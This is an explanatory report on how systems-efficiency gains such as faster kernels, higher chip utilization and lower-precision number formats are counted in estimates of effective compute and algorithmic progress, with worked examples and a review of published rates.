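# How kernel and systems efficiency is counted in estimates of effective compute and algorithmic progress

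## What do effective compute, algorithmic progress and utilization mean?

Effective compute is the computation used to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Doubling the computation therefore increases effective compute by the same amount as switching to a method that needs half the computation. Researchers use it to divide AI progress into growth in computing power and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less computation.

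Some improvements fit neither part cleanly. Engineers rewrite the low-level programs that run on AI chips, spread work better across thousands of chips, and switch to more compact number formats. The chips then finish the same training sooner, although it still requires as many operations as before. These gains are usually called systems efficiency, and where they are counted depends on how an author defines a few terms.

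### Operations, chips and kernels

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers neural networks use. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out two common ways to calculate a model's training compute, because EU law attaches duties to models above certain compute thresholds. The first uses the size of the model and its training data. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (adjustable number) for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took about 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or 7.5 × 10²², floating-point operations (FLOP). The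 second multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak the developer achieved, called utilization. For a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, with an assumed utilization of 50%, this gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Peak speed is the rate a chip would reach if its arithmetic units never stood idle. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 Google DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the H100's peak at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It notes that NVIDIA's specification sheet lists twice that, a figure that holds only for matrices with a special pattern of zeros. Peak speed also depends on the number format, which is a way of storing numbers in a fixed number of bits. The 10¹⁵ figure is for bfloat16 (BF16), which uses 16 bits. A chip can usually do more operations per second with fewer bits per number. For example, the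 peak of Google's TPU v5e is twice as high in an 8-bit integer format as in BF16. NVIDIA's chips gained native 8-bit floating point (FP8) with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and a 4-bit format with Blackwell (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, 2026).

Kernels are the programs that do the arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* defines a kernel as a function that runs on the GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training) when a program on the host computer calls it, with many parallel threads executing it at once. One kernel might multiply two matrices. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix with the standard method takes about 2*mkn* operations in any kernel, but the time it takes varies a great deal. Much of the difference comes from moving data. An H100 can load 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main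 memory, so a kernel has to perform about 300 operations for each byte it loads to keep the arithmetic units busy. A kernel that loads a block of data once and reuses it is faster than one that loads the same block repeatedly, even though both do the same arithmetic.

### Utilization

Utilization (U) is the share of peak speed that goes into operations the model needs. The usual measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU). MFU is the FLOP per second a training step achieves, divided by the peak FLOP per second, counting only the FLOP in one forward pass (the model makes its predictions) and one backward pass (the training program works out how to adjust each parameter). *Performance metrics*, a page in the documentation of the open-source training library MaxText, defines MFU equivalently as the time a training step would take at peak speed divided by the time it does take. A step that would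 take 4 seconds at peak speed but takes 10 has an MFU of 40%.

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) has the same denominator, but its numerator counts every operation the chips perform, needed or not. The main source of extra operations is recomputation. Training normally stores the intermediate results of the forward pass in memory until the backward pass uses them. When memory runs short, engineers discard those results and recalculate them later.

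*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports measurements that show why the difference between MFU and HFU matters. On a model with 22 billion parameters, full recomputation gave a step time of 1.42 seconds. The paper's improved method, which recomputes only the parts that take little compute and splits the work differently between chips, cut that to 1.10 seconds, with an MFU of 41.5% and an HFU of 43.7%. The step times imply that MFU under full recomputation was about 32%. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, which adds roughly a third to the operations, so HFU must have been near 43%. HFU therefore barely changed, even though training became 29% faster. MFU is the better measure of useful work, and the European Commission likewise lets developers leave recomputation out of their compute totals.

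Neither measure is the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display. That figure can stay high while chips are mostly moving data, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out, but MFU falls in that situation.

MFU is accurate only if the model's operations are counted correctly. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA found a job on 288 GPUs that reported an MFU of 54%, while counters on the chips measured less than 26%, because the training software had used the wrong formula for that model's architecture. Reasonable conventions for counting operations also differ. In a language model, each token attends only to earlier tokens, so half of the possible token pairs need no calculation. MaxText used to count those pairs anyway and later stopped, which lowers the reported MFU of an unchanged program, most of all on long texts.

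Utilization also depends on which hours are counted as running time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, is unusually explicit about how it calculates MFU. It excludes recomputation and divides by 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, the BF16 peak of the NVIDIA B300 variant used. MFU was 21% in steady pretraining, the long first phase of training, but slow warm-ups after restarts brought the average down to 18%. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that survived into the finished model; the rest went to crashes, repairs, lost progress and other uses of the cluster. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives a utilization of about 14% over the whole period. A rough check using six operations per active parameter per token gives a similar result. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, the total is about 13% of what 6,144 such chips could have done at peak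 in that time. All three utilization figures are fair descriptions of the same run, so anyone who multiplies utilization by hardware needs to make sure that both cover the same hours.

Pedersen and colleagues report that operators consider 35–50% utilization healthy in training, and they found an average of about 20% across a group of large NVIDIA clusters.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

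Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the FLOP a reference method needs to reach a fixed capability, divided by the FLOP another method needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) brought this measure into wide use with *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the best method of 2019 needed 44 times fewer FLOP to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. OpenAI, where both worked, compared the measure to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a given amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012.

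This measure of algorithmic progress counts operations, so it leaves out utilization. Hernandez and Brown made this clear by contrasting their measure with the dollar cost of training, which also falls when chips improve, cloud prices drop, or engineers use more of the chips' capacity. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same definition to text, under which an algorithm is twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute.

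Effective compute, E, is then the FLOP that a developer performed, multiplied by A. It is the amount of compute the reference method would have needed to produce an equally good model. This amount depends on the chosen reference and on how model quality is measured, so effective compute is always relative, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses. A figure such as "4× effective compute" means little without a qualifier such as "relative to GPT-4, measured by test loss" (a model's average error in predicting unseen text).

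The research group Epoch AI argues that much of what is called algorithmic progress is really better training data, which also lets a model reach a given capability with less compute. A may also vary with the amount of compute used. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If gains grow with scale like that, more compute raises A by itself, and multiplying compute by A is only an approximation, though nearly everyone uses it.

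### The identity and a worked example

These quantities fit together in three steps. Start with hardware-time, H: the number of chips, times running time, times peak FLOP/s in a stated format. This is the most arithmetic the hardware could have done. Multiply by utilization to get performed compute, C, the FLOP that the model needed and received:

C = U × H

Multiply by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute:

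E = A × C = A × U × H

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 chips for 10 days, each with a BF16 peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ten days are 864,000 seconds, so H is 8.64 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% utilization, C is 3.46 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer's algorithm needs half the FLOP of the old one, A is 2 and E is 6.91 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount the old algorithm would have needed to produce an equally good model.

The developer's engineers then write better kernels, which raise utilization from 40% to 50%. The table compares the results before and after this change. Its last row shows how long the 1,000 chips would need to reach a fixed capability, corresponding to 6.91 × 10²³ FLOP of effective compute.

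| | Old algorithm, U = 40% | New algorithm, U = 40% | New algorithm, U = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-time H (10²³ FLOP) | 8.64 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Performed compute C (10²³ FLOP) | 3.46 | 3.46 | 4.32 |
| Algorithmic efficiency A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective compute E (10²³ FLOP) | 3.46 | 6.91 | 8.64 |
| Days to the fixed capability | 20 | 10 | 8 |

The kernels make training 1.25 times faster, and the developer can use that gain in two ways. Training for the full 10 days uses more FLOP and produces a better model. Stopping after 8 days produces the same model as before with the same FLOP, and frees the chips for two days. In that case, the operation count alone doesn't show the gain.

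### Two ways to group the terms

Since E is the product of three terms, one can group them as A × (U × H) or as (A × U) × H.

If utilization (U) is grouped with hardware (H), effective compute is the compute performed times algorithmic efficiency per FLOP. Better kernels then count as more compute. Epoch AI defines effective compute this way, and the definition suits anyone whose data are FLOP counts.

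Grouping U with A separates the hardware a developer has, H, from the hardware-time a given capability requires. The product A × U determines that requirement, which falls from 20 days to 10 to 8 in the table as the product rises. Better kernels now count as efficiency, along with better algorithms. This split is more natural for a developer with a fixed stock of chips, because chip time is the limiting resource.

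Both are correct, and both give 1.25 for the kernels in the example. Errors come from combining a term from one with a term from the other. An analyst who multiplies the growth in performed compute (1.25) by the growth in A × U (also 1.25) gets 1.56, which counts the kernels twice. An analyst who multiplies the growth in hardware-time (1) by the growth in A (1) gets 1, which leaves the kernels out. Most of the disagreement over where to count systems work is about mixtures like these, which are easy to make because "compute" may mean C or H, and "software" may mean A or A × U.

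The placement matters because forecasters extrapolate the terms separately, and the terms have different limits. Hardware-time depends on spending and chip supply. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, and the practical ceiling is lower: according to How To Scale Your Model, an H100 usually reaches only 80–85% of its stated peak. A developer at 40% can therefore only about double its utilization in a given number format. Nobody has identified a comparable ceiling for algorithmic efficiency. If rising utilization contributed to past growth in A × U, extrapolating that growth will predict gains that utilization cannot keep providing.

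How U is classified matters even more in takeoff models, which are quantitative models of how fast AI improves once AI does much of AI research, because these models let research improve some terms and not others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), capability depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Suppose a modeller lets AI researchers raise the first factor and ties the second to purchases of chips. An AI that writes faster kernels then helps speed up its own development only if U is counted as part of algorithmic efficiency rather than training compute.

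## Which improvements reduce the number of operations, and which only run them faster?

Whether an improvement belongs in A or in U depends on how it shortens training. On a given number of chips,

time to a fixed capability = FLOP needed ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × U)

An improvement can reduce the FLOP needed (which raises A), raise utilization, or raise peak throughput by using a number format the chips process faster. The speedup is the product of these changes. Few of the best-known improvements change only one term, and several change two in opposite directions.

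### FlashAttention

FlashAttention is a kernel for attention, the step in which a Transformer works out how much each token should draw on the others. For a text of N tokens, attention computes an N × N matrix of scores, applies softmax to turn each row into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average information from the other tokens. The standard implementation writes the whole matrix to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. The matrix grows with the square of the text's length, from 16 MB for 2,048 tokens to 1 GB for 16,384, according to ICLR Blogposts' *The Evolution of FlashAttention*. Softmax does little arithmetic per byte moved, so the GPU's arithmetic units mostly wait for data.

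*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed most of this traffic. Its kernel splits the matrix into blocks that fit into the small memory beside the arithmetic units. On an NVIDIA A100, that memory is about ten times as fast as main memory, but each of the chip's 108 processors has only 192 KB of it. The kernel computes one block of scores at a time, uses it to update the output, and then discards it.

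Softmax makes this difficult, because each weight depends on a sum over the whole row and the kernel never holds a whole row. It therefore keeps two running numbers per row: the largest score so far, and the sum of e^(score − largest score). When a new block raises the maximum, the kernel corrects the old sum:

new sum = old sum × e^(old max − new max) + block sum × e^(block max − new max)

Suppose a row's first block has the scores 2 and 1, and its second block has 4 and 0. The block sums are 1.37 and 1.02. The combined sum is 1.37 × e^(−2) + 1.02, or 1.20, the same as for all four scores taken together. The kernel rescales the partial output in the same way, so the result matches standard attention except for rounding. The kernel recalculates the scores for the backward pass because that takes less time than fetching them from main memory.

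In a test on an A100 with texts of 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention performed 13% more operations than standard attention (75.2 billion compared with 66.6 billion), but took a third of the time (11.7 milliseconds compared with 35.1). It moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 35.3 GB. The model needs the same operations as before, so A does not change and MFU on this step triples. If A were computed from the operations performed, it would fall.

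A faster kernel can also lead to better models. FlashAttention's memory use grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square, so developers can train on longer texts. Dao and colleagues used this to improve GPT-2's predictions, and also trained the first Transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a test with inputs of 16,000 tokens. If another developer adopts longer texts for this reason and gets a better model per FLOP, the gain will be counted in A even though a kernel made it practical.

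Approximate attention reduces the number of operations by skipping or compressing parts of the score matrix, which can make the count grow only in proportion to the text's length. But Dao and colleagues point out that many of these methods ran no faster than standard attention, because their designers cut arithmetic and neglected memory traffic. In those cases, if quality holds, A rises and U falls by about as much. Dao and colleagues also built a version of FlashAttention that skips blocks, and it ran two to four times as fast as the exact version because it skipped the memory traffic along with the arithmetic.

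### Padding a vocabulary

In February 2023, Andrej Karpathy increased the vocabulary size in nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training models like GPT-2, from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens to 50,304. The 47 extra entries are unused. Karpathy called the change the most dramatic optimization of nanoGPT so far, with a speedup of about 25% (Willison, 2023).

The new number is a multiple of 64. GPU kernels process matrices in tiles of fixed sizes, and a dimension that doesn't divide evenly can force the software to use a slower kernel. According to Karpathy, the padded size leads to a kernel with much higher occupancy, meaning the chip runs more threads at once.

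The padding enlarges the model's output layer by 0.09%, and the whole model by less. By FLOP count alone, the change is therefore a very small loss, although U rises by about 25%. Because the padding changes the model rather than a kernel, sorting improvements by which file the engineer edited would put it in the wrong category. The gain also depends on the chip and its software library. With kernels that handle irregular sizes well, the same 47 entries would add computation without any benefit.

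### Number formats and the moving peak

Lower precision changes the hardware's peak throughput, because shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply. They also take fewer bytes to move. A floating-point format divides its bits between a sign, an exponent, which sets the range of sizes, and a mantissa, which sets how finely numbers can be distinguished. FP8 has either four exponent bits and three mantissa bits or five and two. FP4 has two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so with the sign bit it can represent at most 16 different values.

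Wehrstedt's *fp8 training from Hopper to Blackwell* gives peak speeds for three generations of NVIDIA chips. Ampere reaches 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and has no FP8 arithmetic. Hopper reaches 989 trillion in 16-bit formats and 1,979 trillion in FP8, and Blackwell reaches 2,568 trillion and 5,135 trillion. On both Hopper and Blackwell, halving the number of bits doubles the peak speed.

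The software multiplies values by scaling factors to fit them into so few bits. The simplest recipe uses one factor for a whole matrix. Lockwood's *low precision training* describes finer recipes that use one factor per row or per block, with blocks of 32 values in the MXFP8 format and 16 in NVFP4. Finding the factors and converting the numbers takes extra time compared with 16-bit training.

NVIDIA's *GEMM Profiling Tutorial* times the matrix multiplications in one training step of a model with 5 billion parameters on a B300 chip. These multiplications require about 460 trillion FLOP in every format. The table adds speeds and utilizations calculated from those times. The utilizations assume a BF16 peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, the figure Reflection used for its B300s, and an 8-bit peak twice as high. For NVFP4, they use NVIDIA's statement that the theoretical gain over 8 bits is two to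 three times.

| Format | Time with conversion (ms) | Time without conversion (ms) | Speed with conversion (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 306 | 314 | 1,500 | 2,250 | 67% |
| MXFP8 | 216 | 172 | 2,130 | 4,500 | 47% |
| NVFP4 | 155 | 90 | 2,970 | 9,000–13,500 | 22–33% |

Going from BF16 to NVFP4 nearly doubles the speed and cuts utilization by half or more. Without the conversion work, the speedup would be 3.48 times. The speedup also depends on the size of the multiplication. The smallest of the four matrix multiplications in each layer's forward pass ran only 1.2 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, because conversion took up most of the time saved.

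A fall in MFU after such a switch therefore doesn't indicate worse engineering. Some developers avoid the confusion by keeping the old peak. DeepL, a translation company, divided both its FP8 and BF16 training throughput by the BF16 peak, so its reported MFU rose with speed. Either convention gives the right C if the hardware-time calculation uses the same peak as the MFU. The estimate comes out too high when an analyst multiplies a typical BF16 utilization by an FP8 peak. In NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*, complete training ran 1.32 times as fast in MXFP8 as in BF16, and 1.59 times as fast in NVFP4. Assuming constant utilization would have implied a factor of two for MXFP8, overstating the compute performed by about half.

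Precision can also affect A. Lower precision causes larger rounding errors, so a model may need more training steps to reach the same quality, or training may fail. In NVIDIA's experiments, models trained entirely in NVFP4 diverged, but keeping the last four layers in BF16 was enough to prevent this.

### FP8 in nanochat

In a small trial by Karpathy, all three terms changed at once. His *nanochat* (2025), a successor to nanoGPT, has a leaderboard for the time that eight H100s need to match GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. His entry of 29 January 2026 took 3.04 hours. The entry of 2 February, which used FP8, took 2.91 hours, 4.3% less.

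That comparison does not isolate the effect of FP8, because the earlier model had 24 layers and trained a little longer than is optimal for its size, while the FP8 model had 26 layers and trained a little less than is optimal. A documentation page for the project on Mintlify lists 12 training tokens per parameter for the earlier run and 8.5 for the FP8 run. According to that page, each FP8 step is slightly lower in quality but faster.

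Karpathy separated the effects in a post of 3 February, for which this report relies on a second-hand account, Blockchain.News' *FP8 Training on NVIDIA H100 Cuts Time to GPT-2 to 2.91 Hours* (2026). FP8 doubles the H100's theoretical speed. Each step ran about 7.3% faster, but the speedup was only about 5% after Karpathy adjusted the length of training to make up for the lower quality. Dividing 1.073 by 1.05 suggests that FP8 training needed about 2% more operations. In terms of the three factors, the peak doubled, utilization fell to about 54% of its earlier value, and A fell by about 2%.

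Karpathy blamed the conversion overhead, the parts of training that arithmetic speed does not limit, and the small matrices in a model of GPT-2's size. Measurements on larger models support the last reason. According to the documentation of PyTorch, the library nanochat runs on, FP8 sped up training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 25% on the same kind of chips. With one scaling factor per row instead of one per matrix, the gain was 10%. So the speedup depends heavily on the recipe, even on the same kind of chip with the same peak speed.

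The nanochat leaderboard time later fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours when Karpathy and a contributor switched to a better dataset. That gain belongs in A, because better data does not make the chips faster.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its large layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have many parameters but use only a small part of them for each token. Developers use this design because it reaches a given quality with fewer FLOP, so A rises.

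Utilization tends to fall in mixture-of-experts models because each expert processes only some of the tokens. In BF16, each weight takes two bytes, and each token that passes through it requires two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A kernel that loads an expert's weights once therefore performs about one operation per byte for every token it processes. An H100 needs about 300 operations per byte to stay busy, so each expert needs about 300 tokens at a time. If a layer has 64 experts and each token goes to two of them, an average expert receives one token in 32, so the chips have to process about 9,600 tokens together, compared with 300 for an ordinary layer. Tokens also have to travel between chips to reach their experts, and experts that receive more tokens than average can delay the rest.

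Larger batches make matrix multiplications more efficient, where memory allows. For this reason, PyTorch's *MXFP8 Training for MoEs* raised the number of texts per chip from 1 to 16 in a speed test of Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. At that batch size, training with MXFP8 was 30% faster than with BF16.

Suppose a mixture-of-experts design needs a third of the FLOP, but utilization drops from 40% to 25%. Training on the same chips is then 3 × 25/40, or about 1.9, times as fast. A study of algorithmic efficiency would report a gain of 3, which correctly counts the reduction in operations but overstates the speedup by 60%.

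### Attention variants that save memory

Some changes to a model barely change the operation count but still affect what developers can run in practice. When a Transformer generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token in a KV cache, and it reads the whole cache to produce the next token. Attention normally has many parallel parts, called heads, each with its own keys and values. Multi-query attention shrinks the cache by having all heads share one set of keys and values, and grouped-query attention does so by having each group of heads share one set. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values.

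A model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer, storing 128 numbers per key and per value in a 16-bit format, needs 2.6 MB of key-value cache per token. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 262 GB, more than three times the 80 GB of memory on an H100. If groups of eight heads share their keys and values, the cache shrinks to 33 GB. Each head still compares the new token with every earlier one, so most of the attention arithmetic remains.

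Generation speeds up because the chips spend most of that time reading memory, and smaller caches leave less to read. They also let the chips serve more texts at once, which raises utilization further. The gain is much smaller in training, where the model processes whole texts in parallel. A study that measured A by the FLOP needed to reach a given training loss would find almost no gain, or a slight loss if sharing reduces quality.

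These variants can also reduce the benefit of lower-precision number formats. Shared keys and values come from smaller weight matrices, and PyTorch's engineers found that these matrices in Llama 4 Scout were too small to benefit from conversion to MXFP8.

### The Transformer and the LSTM

Part of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM comes from better hardware utilization, although the switch between them usually counts as the leading example of algorithmic progress. An LSTM carries a summary of the text from one token to the next, so it cannot start on token 500 before it has finished token 499. During training, a Transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, because it already has the whole text.

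With a batch of 32 texts of 1,000 tokens each, a Transformer applies its weights to all 32,000 tokens together, while the recurrent part of an LSTM applies its weights to only 32 tokens at each step. By the same arithmetic as for the experts, the LSTM performs about 32 operations per byte if the kernel reloads the weights at every step. That is roughly a tenth of what an H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. Special kernels can keep an LSTM's weights close to those units, but the 1,000 steps still have to run in order. A larger batch would also raise utilization, but beyond some size each additional text contributes less to learning, so training takes more FLOP.

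Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the two architectures, but they measured only the number of operations. The Transformer's advantage in running time on GPUs was probably larger because of its parallelism. On a processor that performs one operation at a time, parallelism would not help, and only the saving in FLOP would remain.

### Where the boundary holds

The table sets out how each change affects the terms. "FLOP needed" leaves out recomputation.

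| Improvement | FLOP needed | Utilization | Peak | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Unchanged | Up 3× on attention | Unchanged | Attention 3× faster in the A100 test |
| Approximate attention | Down | Down | Unchanged | Often no faster |
| Vocabulary padding | Up by less than 0.1% | Up about 25% | Unchanged | About 25% faster |
| BF16 to 8-bit formats | Up slightly (about 2% in nanochat) | Down | Up 2× | About 5% faster in nanochat, 10–32% in larger models |
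| BF16 to NVFP4 | May rise | Down further | Up 4–6× | Up to 1.6× faster in NVIDIA's test |
| Better training data | Down | Unchanged | Unchanged | Faster in proportion |
| Mixture of experts | Down | Usually down | Unchanged | Faster, but by less than the FLOP saving |
| Shared or compressed keys and values | Nearly unchanged | Up in generation | Unchanged | Generation faster, longer texts affordable |
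| LSTM to Transformer | Down at the scales tested | Up on parallel chips | Unchanged | Faster by more than the FLOP saving |

The lower half of the table shows why U measures more than the quality of the engineering. The model and the chip together set the maximum utilization, and engineers determine how close a program gets to it. An LSTM with excellent kernels can have a lower U than a Transformer with mediocre ones. A new architecture may change the maximum, and a new generation of chips changes it by a different amount for each architecture.

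Model designers and chipmakers also respond to each other, so credit for a gain can be impossible to divide. FP8 training needs both chips with fast FP8 arithmetic and a recipe that keeps training stable. The recipe doesn't speed up arithmetic on an Ampere chip, and training can't use Hopper's doubled FP8 peak without a recipe. Kernels also change with the hardware. According to ICLR Blogposts, the fourth version of FlashAttention is a redesign for Blackwell, on which matrix multiplication is no longer attention's main bottleneck. Even a detailed record of improvements may not separate those that reduce the number of operations from those that run them faster. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists successive records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly, and one entry combines FP8 in the output layer with a new learning-rate schedule.

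The boundary is still usable for many changes. If a change leaves the model's calculations the same except for rounding, as FlashAttention does, A does not change and the whole gain belongs in U. The same is true of better scheduling and sending data between chips while they compute. If a change improves what the model learns from each step without changing the work in that step, as better data does, the whole gain belongs in A. For changes to architectures and number formats, an analyst can still measure the FLOP and time needed to reach the same capability on one type of chip, then divide the speedup between A and the rate at which the chip does useful work. That split is exact for the chip tested, but only the FLOP part carries over to another chip.

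## Do published estimates of algorithmic progress include kernel and utilization gains?

Most published rates of algorithmic progress exclude kernel and utilization gains, because they compare the number of operations that different models needed. Rates based on prices or training costs include those gains. Some recent estimates aim to compare operations, but some of their compute figures may come from multiplying chip time by an assumed utilization, in which case real utilization gains can be miscounted as algorithmic progress. Several of the best-known rates are near 3× a year regardless of what they measure, so readers can't tell from the rate alone whether it includes kernel and utilization gains.

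### Counts of operations

For each image classifier they tested, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the FLOP per training image by the number of images in one pass over the data and by the number of passes the model took to match AlexNet's accuracy. That product doesn't include chips or hours, so U cannot affect it. EfficientNet-b0, the best model of 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the FLOP per pass, which gives the 44× gain over seven years. That is a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7× a year.

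The same paper lists faster kernels, better GPU utilization and lower-precision arithmetic among the reasons 44× could be too low. Hernandez and Brown's idea of algorithmic efficiency was therefore broader than what they measured, and later work has the same mismatch.

They also report that the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger classifier, fell 10× in about four years. In DawnBench, a public training contest, the cost of reaching the same accuracy fell 184×, from $2,323 to $12.60, within a year of the contest's announcement. A cost-based rate can therefore be many times an operation-based one, but the gap doesn't measure utilization, because the periods differ and the dollar figure also reflects cheaper chips and cloud services.

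The 44× figure is also sensitive to small choices. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) replaced the comparison of record-setting models with a statistical model fitted to many image classifiers. They found that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Ho and colleagues then applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, their equation is

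loss = a ÷ (N × e^(g_N × t))^α + b ÷ (D × e^(g_D × t))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The constants a, b, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow, while g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token count for more. Because training takes about 6 × N × D operations, algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate g_N + g_D. In the paper's preferred version, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, which means it falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year. One other version predicted the data very slightly better but was more complicated and gave no single rate of progress.

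The equation has no terms for chips, hours or utilization. A laboratory that raises its utilization can use a larger N or D, which the equation counts as more compute. This consistently applies the grouping A × (U × H). However, the paper's introduction lists FlashAttention as an algorithmic improvement in language modelling. The method could capture FlashAttention's effect only indirectly, through the longer texts it makes practical.

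This estimate has become less precise since 2024. The first version gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to 64× to 1.5× a year.

### Experiments and the role of scale

A statistical fit cannot show which innovations produced the gain. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular changes, such as a newer optimizer or a different way of encoding word positions, and compared the FLOP each version needed to reach the same loss. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Both figures are far below the 22,000× that Ho and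 colleagues' rate implies for the period.

Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the amount of compute. These are the experiments Epoch AI cites for the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. Extrapolated, that advantage reaches 77× at the compute budgets of 2017. For 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they reconstruct the total from these parts:

- 352× from replacing the LSTM with an early style of Transformer;
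- 3.7× from "Chinchilla" scaling, a better balance between model size and amount of training data;
- 2.6× from everything else they included.

The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. In logarithmic terms, 88% of it comes from the first two items, whose benefit depends on scale. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930×, and both Tadepalli and Epoch AI's 2026 evidence review use results from that version. The 2.6× figure is the same in both versions.

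These totals rest on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the budgets in question. Gundlach and colleagues tested their results by changing the measured difference in scaling between the two architectures by 25% in either direction. The two scale-dependent items still made up most of the gain, but the multipliers could change a lot.

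If the result holds, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20× in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 1.3× a year. The rate depends just as much on the reference model. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant 2× advantage over an ordinary Transformer, which is a growth rate of zero.

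Gundlach and colleagues explicitly place FlashAttention and parallelization methods outside FLOP efficiency. They describe FlashAttention as saving time and energy without changing the FLOP count. The switch to the Transformer is their largest contributor, at 72% of the logarithmic gain, but they don't measure the further gain from the Transformer keeping parallel chips much busier than an LSTM can.

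Kernels also affect A indirectly, because A depends on scale. Compute budgets in the study's timeline grow 4.1× a year and efficiency relative to the LSTM grows 1.63×, so efficiency rises roughly with the 0.35th power of compute. If better kernels lift utilization from 40% to 50% on the same chips, performed compute rises by 25% and A, measured against an LSTM, rises by about 8%, although nobody has changed the algorithm. An operation count records this 8% as algorithmic progress, which is correct under its own definition.

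### Compute figures inferred from chip time

Estimates from 2025 mostly relate a model's benchmark results to its release date and its total training compute. Epoch AI's review collects them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found 6× a year with their main method, and 10× and 20× with two others. Scher (2025) found a median of 16×, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found 3×. The review's own best guess is 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. (Post-training is the later phase in which developers teach a finished language model to follow instructions or to reason.)

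All of these estimates need a figure for each model's training compute, which developers often don't publish. If a model's parameter and token counts are known, an analyst can calculate the number of operations from them. Otherwise, analysts usually use chip time and utilization, but few developers disclose utilization. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommend assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models. The documentation of Epoch AI's model database gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. When a developer doesn't report utilization, Epoch AI takes a value from comparable models of about the same time.

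When an analyst estimates training compute by assuming a fixed utilization, gains in utilization can be counted as algorithmic progress. Suppose two models reach the same capability two years apart. The later team has an algorithm that needs half the FLOP, and it has also raised utilization from 30% to 45%. An analyst who knows only the chip time and assumes 30% for both would estimate that the FLOP required fell threefold, when it actually fell twofold.

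| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-time H (10²³ FLOP) | 10 | 3.33 |
| True utilization | 30% | 45% |
| True training compute (10²³ FLOP) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Compute inferred from chip time at 30% (10²³ FLOP) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Compute counted from parameters and tokens (10²³ FLOP) | 3.0 | 1.5 |

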